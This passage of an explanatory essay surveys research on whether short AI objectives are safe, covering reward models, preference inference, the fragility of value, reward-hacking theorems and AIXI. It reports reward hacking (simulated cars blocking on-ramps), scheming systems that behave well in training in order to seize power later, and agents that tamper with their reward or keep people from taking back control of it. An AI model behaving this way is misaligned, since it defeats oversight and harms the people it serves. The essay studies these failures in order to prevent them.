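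Akaike's argument applies only to models fitted to data with random errors, and an engineer who writes a one-line reward hasn't fitted it to any data. A list of patches is a partial exception. Suppose a warehouse robot hits someone in a yellow jacket, and the engineers add a rule against hitting yellow jackets. They have fitted the rule too closely to one accident, and "don't hit people" would be shorter and better. But they know it would be better only because they know jacket colour is irrelevant. Deleting the rule altogether would make the objective even shorter, but it would make the robot worse.

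Kelly's advice to start simple and revise later applies to objectives if the first mistakes do no lasting harm and the system accepts correction. Those conditions may hold in a simulator, but they are poor assumptions for a system that already runs a power grid.

### When the objective is a hypothesis

Chatbot developers often rely on people's judgments instead of writing down what makes an answer good. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. Then they train the chatbot to earn high scores. The reward model is both a specified objective and a hypothesis about what people want, fitted to noisy data.

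Here the case against needless complexity does apply. People who compare hundreds of answers sometimes lose concentration or click the wrong button. Suppose a simple model scores answers for accuracy and clarity, with two adjustable parameters. A second model adds 30 parameters for particular words, including a bonus for mentioning Tuesdays, and improves the log-likelihood by 12. Akaike's method subtracts 30 for the extra parameters, so it favors the simple model. The Tuesday bonus probably came from a few stray clicks, and a chatbot trained on it would bring up Tuesdays for no reason. Parameter counts are a crude measure of a neural network's complexity, but the reason for ignoring stray clicks is the same.

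Some errors are systematic, though. Suppose people can't check an answer's references and are impressed by length, and the longer answer in every pair they see is also the more accurate one. "Prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more accurate answer" then fit their choices equally well. The rule about length is far simpler, since a few lines of code can count words but can't recognise accuracy. A penalty for complexity would wrongly select the rule about length, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

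Missing data can cause the same problem. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference page on AI alignment, supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and warns that labelled examples might fail to determine 50 of them. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so as many as 2^400 descriptions could fit the examples perfectly. The simplest of these is the right one only if the part of what people want that the examples leave out is simple.

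Training a chatbot against a reward model also undermines Akaike's assumption that new data come from the same source as the old, because training pushes the chatbot towards whichever answers score highest, including kinds that nobody rated.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Even with unlimited data, a system can't work out what people want without an assumption about how their choices relate to their wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simplicity can't replace that assumption. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes people's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it.

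Their model of a person has three parts. The policy, π, is what the person does in every situation. The reward function, *R*, gives a value between -1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, so *p*(*R*) = π. It contains all of the person's rationality, forgetfulness and bias. The observer has to work out both *p* and *R* from π alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

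Suppose Dana eats cake every evening. Perhaps Dana wants cake and is good at getting it, or wants to be healthy and has little self-control. An AI that believed the first explanation would buy more cake, and one that believed the second might hide it. Every reward function is compatible with Dana's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and eats the cake anyway. Guessing wrong could be serious, because whatever the AI does, its result under some reward function falls short of the best possible one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

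Researchers usually escape from results like this by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. But some absurd accounts of Dana are very simple by that measure:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | Dana wants nothing, and eats cake anyway |
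| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Dana does, 0 for anything else | Dana is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what Dana does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever Dana does, 0 for anything else | Dana hates everything Dana does and always chooses the worst option |

Running the planner on the reward function in any account that fits Dana reproduces Dana's behaviour, so no such account can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A short program can turn that description into any of the accounts in the table. The second, for example, needs little more than a loop that finds the highest-scoring action. If the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the extra steps take a few hundred, each absurd account is at most a few hundred bits longer than the shortest account that fits. It therefore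 can't be much longer than the true account, and it may be a lot shorter.

Ruling out these three by hand wouldn't solve the problem, because another wrong account is almost exactly as simple as the true one. It reverses the sign of the true reward function and pairs it with a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite but otherwise plans as the true planner does. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. An AI that adopted this account would try to bring about the opposite of what Dana wants.

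These results hold only in "reasonable" programming languages, those whose basic steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the true account is just "0". Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account is considerably longer than the shortest one, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about.

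The conjecture is the weakest part of their case, because an account can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. If Dana's behaviour does result from certain wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program that generates it may well include both. The absurd accounts in the table would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would have to contain it.

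Another objection is that the same argument would count against Ockham's razor in physics, which few people think physicists should give up. One can split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws of nature, and one such split starts with nothing and adds a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. By the argument's reasoning, this split is nearly as simple as any other. Physics differs, though, because physicists can run new experiments, and a bare list of past events predicts nothing about them. No experiment could tell the accounts of Dana apart, because they agree about what Dana would do in every possible situation. Asking Dana doesn't help either, because saying "I wish I had more self-control" is one more piece of behaviour, and taking it as sincere and correct already assumes something about Dana's planner.

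The minus signs are harder to dismiss. In physics, two minus signs that cancel leave the predictions unchanged, but an AI meant to help Dana takes the reward function out of the pair and acts on it alone, so its sign matters a great deal. The pair with the minus signs is only a few bits longer, which is too small a difference to rely on, especially since describing the pairs in a different language could reverse it.

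Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are mistaken, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Reward models usually rely on the assumption that people tend to choose the better answer and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the absurd accounts of Dana, but it also counts systematic mistakes as preferences. If people keep choosing long answers because length impresses them, the model will reward length as if they wanted it.

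### Are human values too complex for a short objective?

A short hand-written objective can be complete only if what the designers want can also be described briefly. The best-known argument that it can't is from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A wheelchair user whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells it to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive, unburned and not traumatised, and would rather the dog survived too. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," Yudkowsky concludes. A long list of exceptions doesn't solve the problem either,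 and Yudkowsky compares it to programming a calculator one sum at a time.

Arbital separates three claims within this view: human values consist of many independent facts, no short principle generates them all, and losing a small part of them can destroy almost everything worthwhile. It supports the first claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure.

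Arbital supports the second claim with a counting argument. Hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be compressed to 990 bytes, so we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail. But this is true of strings picked at random, and the same argument would have counted against short laws of physics. The failure of actual attempts is better evidence. Jeremy Bentham, for example, tried to reduce all value to pleasure, but most people who think about a brain wired for constant pleasure feel that something is missing.

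Arbital accepts Ockham's razor for questions of fact. Finding the truth has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence", which is why brains that evolved to find fruit could also discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that gives good answers to three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth. On this view, the success of simple hypotheses in science is no reason to expect simplicity to be a good guide to choosing objectives.

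The third claim is known as the fragility of value. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued discoveries but not conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. *Complexity of value*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, compares leaving out a value to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. Yudkowsky grants that not every omission would be this bad.

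If all three claims are true, a powerful system that maximises a short objective is almost certainly unsafe. A long objective is hardly safer, since one that includes 95% of what matters could still lead to a worthless future. Only a practically complete objective would be safe, and few long objectives are that complete.

*But exactly how complex and fragile* questions whether the examples are representative. In each one, somebody left out a value entirely. A system that learned from many examples would make different and perhaps milder mistakes, just as image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces. The examples also depend on an AI taking over the world suddenly and keeping its values forever. If AI gains influence slowly, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows.

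These doubts weaken the claim that any omission is fatal. They are less reassuring about a system that searches hard for whatever scores highest, since it may find the cases where its learned values are wrong. Yudkowsky now puts more weight on that problem than on near misses, arguing that current methods can't get that close to human values.

### Referring to values without spelling them out

People asking for help rarely spell out their values. They say "get my mother out" and rely on the rescuer to understand. A system that had already learned what people value could follow an equally short instruction. Arbital explicitly allows for this, since its thesis covers only objectives that must be complete as written, without further learning about people.

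Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made this practical. GPT-4 could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and people could ask it directly for its judgment. Barnett thought this made specifying what people want easier than Yudkowsky and colleagues had expected. If he is right, the complexity of value means only that programmers can't write the values out by hand.

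Yudkowsky replied that it had never seemed hard to get a very intelligent system to *predict* what people want. He said the hard part is getting the system to pursue it, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the right preferences a small target. Another commenter remarked that a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good would also be short. That comparison seems unfair, since a language model can be part of the system and have access to everything relevant to a decision. But asking the model for a judgement doesn't make the system act on it.

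The length of a written objective no longer shows how much of human values it covers. "Do what I would want" is five words long, but if the system understands the words and acts on them, it draws on everything it has learned about the speaker. "Maximise profit" is also short, but it brings in much less.

### Safety without complete values

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, grants for the sake of argument that value is fragile, but doubts that a safe system needs complete values. The arguments for fragility concern a system that cares about the long-run future and optimises it as hard as possible. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should aim to build one, and points out that even a system with perfect values would have reason to take over the world. He thinks it is better to aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

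Such a system has to judge actions rather than rank possible futures. Suppose telling the truth now will lead it to tell five lies later. A system that minimises the number of lies would lie now, but one that rejects dishonest actions would tell the truth.

Carlsmith expects a filter to tolerate mistakes better than a goal does. A system might learn "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. It could still reject the dishonest actions that matter in practice, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. Similarly, a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can sort photographs well, though it might produce something bizarre if it had to create the most cat-like image possible. Even if a system looked for the most schmonest action possible, that action probably wouldn't be taking over the world,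 whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a system a reason to seek power.

Carlsmith says nobody has yet made a comparable case that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a slight error in it would probably lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith describes several problems with relying on filters. People will want some systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and a system that does so has a reason to look for gaps in the filter. A system forbidden to lie might find a way to gain power without lying. When the stakes are high, a system may break a prohibition that is weighted too lightly, but weighting it too heavily may make the system too cautious to be useful. A scheming system, which behaves well in training only to gain power later, would appear to have a good filter when it doesn't. Carlsmith is most hopeful about moderately capable systems with few opportunities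 to seize power, and calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on strange, poorly understood motives in systems smarter than people.

If Carlsmith is right, a short objective can leave out most of what people value and still be safe, so the complexity of value isn't a general reason to distrust short objectives. But that doesn't mean a short objective is likely to be safe. "Make as much money as possible" and "reject any action that breaks the law" are about equally short, but only the second limits what a system may do.

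### Facts that would make simplicity informative

Sober's view, in a passage from 1994 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that parsimony may be reasonable in two fields for entirely unrelated reasons. For AI, the relevant facts would concern a particular system, its designers, its training and its data. Any of the following could make the simplicity of an objective some evidence of safety:

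- What the designers want in this task really is short. The rules of chess define winning completely, but no rules define a clean home.
- Short objectives for this kind of system usually restrict its actions, while long ones usually give it more to maximise.
- In the case of a reward model, people's errors are mostly random, the developers have corrected for the systematic ones, and the answers it will score resemble the ones people rated.
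- Inspectors have examined the objective, and they catch more of the flaws in short objectives than in long ones.
- Short objectives come mainly from designers who understand the task well. A team may write one line because it has worked on a problem for years, or because it is in a hurry.
- Training is more likely to give a system the goal its designers specified when that goal is short.

Simplicity would be a warning sign if the opposite of some of these facts were true. For example, a one-line objective is a reason to worry if most such objectives come from teams in a hurry. The risk also depends on what the system can do. The grid agent that Marklund and colleagues imagine is dangerous partly because it can change the safety thresholds itself. If it could only suggest changes to an engineer who understood the thresholds, the same short objective would be much less concerning.

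## Mathematical results on objectives that leave things out

Most short objectives leave something out, but some omissions are harmless. For example, someone ordering a coffee doesn't need to specify the colour of the cup. Researchers have tried to prove which omissions matter, and their results depend at least as much on what the system can do as on what the objective includes.

### Merging distinctions without reversing them

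A reward function ranks policies, which are plans for what to do in every situation. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When one function is the true reward, which expresses the intended objective, and the other is a proxy for it, switching from one of those policies to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

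Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and a plan is worth the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose each room is worth 1, written [1, 1, 1], and the proxy omits the kitchen, [1, 1, 0]. This omission is safe because a plan that scores higher on the proxy must clean more of the attic and bedroom, and the value of each extra room is enough to offset a dirty kitchen. But if the proxy also omits the bedroom, [1, 0, 0], cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though it leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

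A proxy can also include every room but ignore how much their values differ. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any one. Even the attic and bedroom together are worth 2.5, while the kitchen is worth 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen. The proxy is equally short in both cases, so its length doesn't indicate whether it is safe.

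Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a "simplification" only if it merges some of the true reward's distinctions without reversing any or adding new ones. Flattening [1, 1.5, 2] to [1, 1, 1] is a simplification. Dropping the kitchen from [1, 1, 1] is safe but isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when the two are equally valuable. A simplification can take more words to state than the true reward, as when a runner is rewarded for distance rounded down to the nearest kilometre instead of for distance.

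### What happens when the robot can act at random

The proxy [1, 1, 0] was safe when the robot had to choose a definite plan. Suppose the robot can also choose its actions at random. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 50% is worth 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though the second has the higher true reward.

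Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if the functions are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent reward functions rank all policies identically, and a trivial one gives every policy the same score.

Suppose the proxy gives policies A and B the same score, but A is really better. Now add to A a tiny chance of doing something that scores worse on the proxy. A's proxy score drops just below B's, but if the chance is small enough, A is still really better. (If nothing scores worse than A, add to B a tiny chance of something that scores better.) So a proxy that gives two policies the same score when one is really better must also rank some other pair in the wrong order. This argument requires a system that can pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Skalse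 and colleagues also prove the theorem for systems that must use the same probabilities every time they are in a given situation, provided there are finitely many situations and actions. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

They infer that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. A thousand-page reward function that ranks two policies wrongly is hackable too. The theorem applies to nearly every imperfect objective, whatever its length, so it is not evidence against short objectives in particular.

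The definition is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, however small the harm and however unlikely the system is to find that pair. This includes cases in which a very good policy scores poorly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward undervalues doing so. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

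### Fewer options can make a short objective safe

Skalse and colleagues claimed that an unhackable proxy always exists when a system chooses from a finite list of policies, but their theorem omitted a condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later occasions. When the condition holds, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The claim can fail without the condition, as it does when there are only two policies and one is really better. Their visit counts always lie on a line, and any proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or reverses it, which makes it hackable.

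The proof doesn't help a designer much. It starts from the true reward, changes it gradually towards its opposite, and stops at the first point where two differently ranked policies tie. A designer who could do this would already have the true reward and wouldn't need a proxy. Designers would also find it hard to guess which policies a simplification can rank equally. Skalse and colleagues examine a tiny environment with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, a simplification can rank the worst two equally, but no non-trivial simplification can do the same for the middle two.

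Taking options away can never make an unhackable proxy hackable, because every pair of policies that remains was there before. It can also make a bad proxy safe without changing the objective. Suppose the cleaning robot has the proxy [1, 0, 0], which failed because it ranked the attic above the other two rooms together. If the battery lasts for only one room and the robot can't act at random, that comparison never arises. All three rooms are worth 1 to the owner, who loses nothing when the robot picks the attic.

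This is harder to arrange for more capable systems. Neural networks usually produce probabilities for their actions, so they could learn infinitely many policies. And a coding agent limited to a short list of approved actions would lose much of its value.

### When the omitted things compete for resources

The cleaning robot neglects the kitchen but doesn't damage it. Omissions are more dangerous when the system can use up things the objective leaves out to get more of what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world in which people care about *L* attributes and always want more of each, but the proxy objective includes fewer than *L*. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value.

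In their example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

The figures below illustrate what could happen if no attribute can fall below zero and the system raises revenue and engagement equally while cutting diversity and well-being equally.

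| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system raises utility, because revenue and engagement start out low. Utility peaks when all four attributes are at 5, but the proxy score can still rise, so the system keeps raising it. The final step adds about 0.14 to the proxy score and removes the last 2 points of diversity and well-being.

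Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is typical. If a proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, and the system settles in a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little further to increase an included one.

That final state need not be terrible, but a further theorem gives conditions under which it is. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then pursuing any proxy of this kind that leaves something out will eventually push utility down to any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some level, a system can pursue some incomplete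 proxy to the limit while utility keeps returning to at least that level.

The set is usually compact because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue is worth less, or uses more resources, than the one before, so a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually becomes a bad one. If the value and resource use of each further unit stayed constant for every attribute, the condition would fail, and leaving an attribute out might do no harm.

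In the illustration, the floor of zero limits the damage, so we can compare shorter and longer proxies. Under full optimisation, a proxy that adds up one attribute ends with a utility of 10, two attributes give 14.1, three give 17.3, and all four give 20. Longer proxies do better here, but only the complete list ends above the starting point of 17.6. The improvement comes from covering more of what people care about, which isn't quite the same as length, since "add up all four" is at least as short as a list of three.

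### Mentioning everything is not enough

Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave out some attributes entirely, when a proxy can also include every attribute but combine them crudely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They find conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic, meaning that the expected value to people falls to its minimum as the system's power to optimise grows without limit.

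They also study proxies that give the right value to almost every state of the world. In one example, a system controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7 and turning only the first at 0.4. Turning both causes a crash, worth 0. A proxy could get the first three values right but give the crash a value of 1, and a powerful system would then cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic with just one wrong value. With 20 switches, a proxy could be right about more than a million settings and wrong about only one, and still be disastrous.

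A much cruder objective would have worked better. "Turn as few trains as possible" ranks the two single turns equally, which people value differently, but it ranks letting both trains go straight first and the crash last. This is a simplification in Skalse and colleagues' sense, at least when the system must choose one of the four settings outright. So a short objective that is vague about values can be safer than a detailed one that is almost always exact. The theorem shows that catastrophic proxies can pass a test of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one.

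Marklund and colleagues come closest to a theorem against short objectives as such. They prove that a message of *k* bits can't give a proxy more than *k* bits of information about what its designers want. If avoiding catastrophe required a million bits of this information, no objective built from a message of half a million bits could be relied on to avoid it. The bound applies when the proxy depends on the designers' wishes only through that message, so it doesn't cover a system that can learn about those wishes in other ways.

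### How hard the system pushes

Most of these failures happen only when a system optimizes its objective very hard. The recommender did well until it optimized its objective too hard. Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore partly about how hard people optimize for the measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of its error, meaning how likely very large errors are. Suppose diners choose restaurants by their online ratings. The top-rated places will be good if ratings are never wrong by more than half a star, but if a few restaurants buy thousands of fake reviews, the very top of the list will be mostly cheats. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong"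 when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome gets progressively worse as the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to that of the goal.

It also matters whether large errors coincide with bad outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines a case where they do, because the size of the error depends on the goal. In that case, errors with a lighter tail make the true value fall faster, so light tails aren't always reassuring.

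None of this depends on the proxy's length. A pass-or-fail test is short, and its error on any one answer is limited. A learned reward model with billions of parameters may give enormous scores to a few bizarre answers.

One way to avoid the harm from optimizing a proxy too hard is to stop in time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that apply a proxy while a language model is answering, rather than during training. Under fairly general conditions, as optimization pressure increases, the true reward always rises, always falls, or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, someone who could measure it could increase the pressure until it stopped rising. Marklund and colleagues similarly conclude that, for a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, limiting the system's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and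 produces something valuable. In practice, it is difficult to find the right level of pressure or capability without going past it.

Planning fewer steps ahead can also help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about systems that have the right objective but a flawed model of how their actions affect the world. Such a flaw can also reverse the ranking of two policies. The paper proposes ignoring small reversals, and bounds their size by the model's error times the square of the planning horizon. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore raises the multiplier on the error from 100 to 10,000.

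### Staying close to familiar behaviour

People usually choose a proxy because it works under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. The definition requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations encountered by a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

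Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise it, the cars blocked the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic already on the highway sped up, and the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between average speed and short journeys in normal driving did not reflect it.

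Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy. Let *r* be the correlation, *G* the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and *D* the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour strays. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, the gain in true reward is at least (*G* − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)) / *r* standard deviations.

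Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *G* is 1.5. A policy that spends all its time on things the base policy does 20% of the time has a *D* of 4, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the base policy does those things only 2% of the time, *D* is 49 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

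| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.15 | -0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | -12.26 | -29.57 | -11.17 | -2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -47.6 | -43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The "proxy alone" and "proxy with penalty" columns use the same proxies, so the difference in results comes entirely from how far the system could stray. In traffic control and insulin dosing, a flawed proxy with a penalty did nearly as well as the true reward. In the pandemic task, it improved only slightly on the base policy. The table somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it shows the best penalty strength for each task, and someone who didn't know the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

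Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise this approach for relying on a single fixed proxy. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their tighter bound guarantees a gain of about 0.41 in the example above, instead of 0.375. In their experiments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies. But both guarantees depend on knowing the correlation, and neither covers behaviour that the base policy never shows, which a system meant to discover something new will need.

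### Changing the objective along the way

At first, the recommender's two-attribute proxy increased utility by shifting resources towards revenue and engagement, which started at 2 each. Further shifts reduced utility only after all four attributes had reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining utility by updating the proxy. At each stage, they should list the attributes that would add the most utility per unit of resources, then change the list or stop the system before other attributes would add more.

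The proof requires that the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. It also requires that people can still change the objective or switch the system off. If the system might be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

A system could also be designed to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the illustration, though, such a system could achieve nothing, because diversity and well-being were already using most of the resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods, with a careful choice of attributes at each stage, leads to the best achievable state. Combining them would be difficult in practice, since the system would have to protect attributes that nobody had told it about.

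In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) offer a more practical way to revise an objective. They train a system on a hand-written proxy and ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the process repeats. Where the proxy ranks two behaviours wrongly, they favour lowering the reward for the worse one over raising it for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve proxies that reward some behaviour too highly. On standard tests of reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

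These results support writing a short objective as a first draft, at least in a simulator, where a bad draft harms nobody. But the people in the experiments were also simulated, and their choices came from the true reward plus random mistakes, so the experiments don't show what would happen if people consistently preferred the wrong thing. The repaired objective is also no longer short, because it adds a neural network to the original proxy, and nobody can check a neural network just by reading it.

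## Simple agent designs examined on paper

Unlike a neural network, a design on paper can be short enough to read and exact enough to reason about. Several researchers have published designs for powerful agents that can be written as a single equation or sentence, and others have worked out what might go wrong if someone built them.

### AIXI, an agent in one line

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action in one line. Braces show what each symbol ranges over:

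aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k and m | The present step and the last step of AIXI's life |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward at step k |
| max, arg max | The value of the best action, and the best action itself |
| Σ | A sum over all the possibilities in the braces |
| U | A universal computer |
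| q | A program, which serves as a hypothesis about the world |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | Given these actions, program q produces exactly these observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |

AIXI keeps every program that fits its experience, weights each one by its length as in Solomonoff's method, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Suppose it is choosing between two levers and only two programs remain, of 3 and 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Under the first program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the second, the left gives 0 and the right gives 5. The weighted reward is 1/8 for the left lever and 5/32 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one, even though the shorter program is four times as probable.

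AIXI's design and its objective, to maximise the sum of its rewards, are both very short. Hutter defends this brevity by noting that a one-line formula generates elaborate fractals and simple physical laws give rise to chemistry, so ideal rational behaviour might also have a short description. His argument is about intelligence and gives no reason to expect good behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but an approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error.

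The equation also leaves the choice of U open. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, under some choices of U, a world where any break from routine ends all reward forever might have a very short description. AIXI could then stick to its routine and never learn that it isn't in such a world, because testing this would risk all future reward.

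### Taking control of the reward

AIXI's equation has no term for where the reward comes from, but in practice somebody has to send it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) recounts that Hutter had noticed by 2005 that AIXI might manipulate or threaten that person. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices and treat it as reward, but he later saw that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness.

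*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains why AIXI would do this. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the others. If there is a way to take over the world and hold down the key, AIXI will find and carry it out. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid with one square that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10^16. This illustrates the incentive, but the designers deliberately built the opportunity into the grid.

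*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument beyond AIXI. For example, a gardening robot's owner might type a score into a keypad every evening. The robot could conclude that its goal is a beautiful garden or a high number from the keypad, since both hypotheses fit every score it has received. It could test them by typing in a 10 itself one evening when the garden is a mess. If it receives the reward, the garden hypothesis has failed, and the robot has a reason to control the keypad and stop anyone from taking it back.

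Their argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning far ahead in a world it has to learn about:

- thinks of hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does
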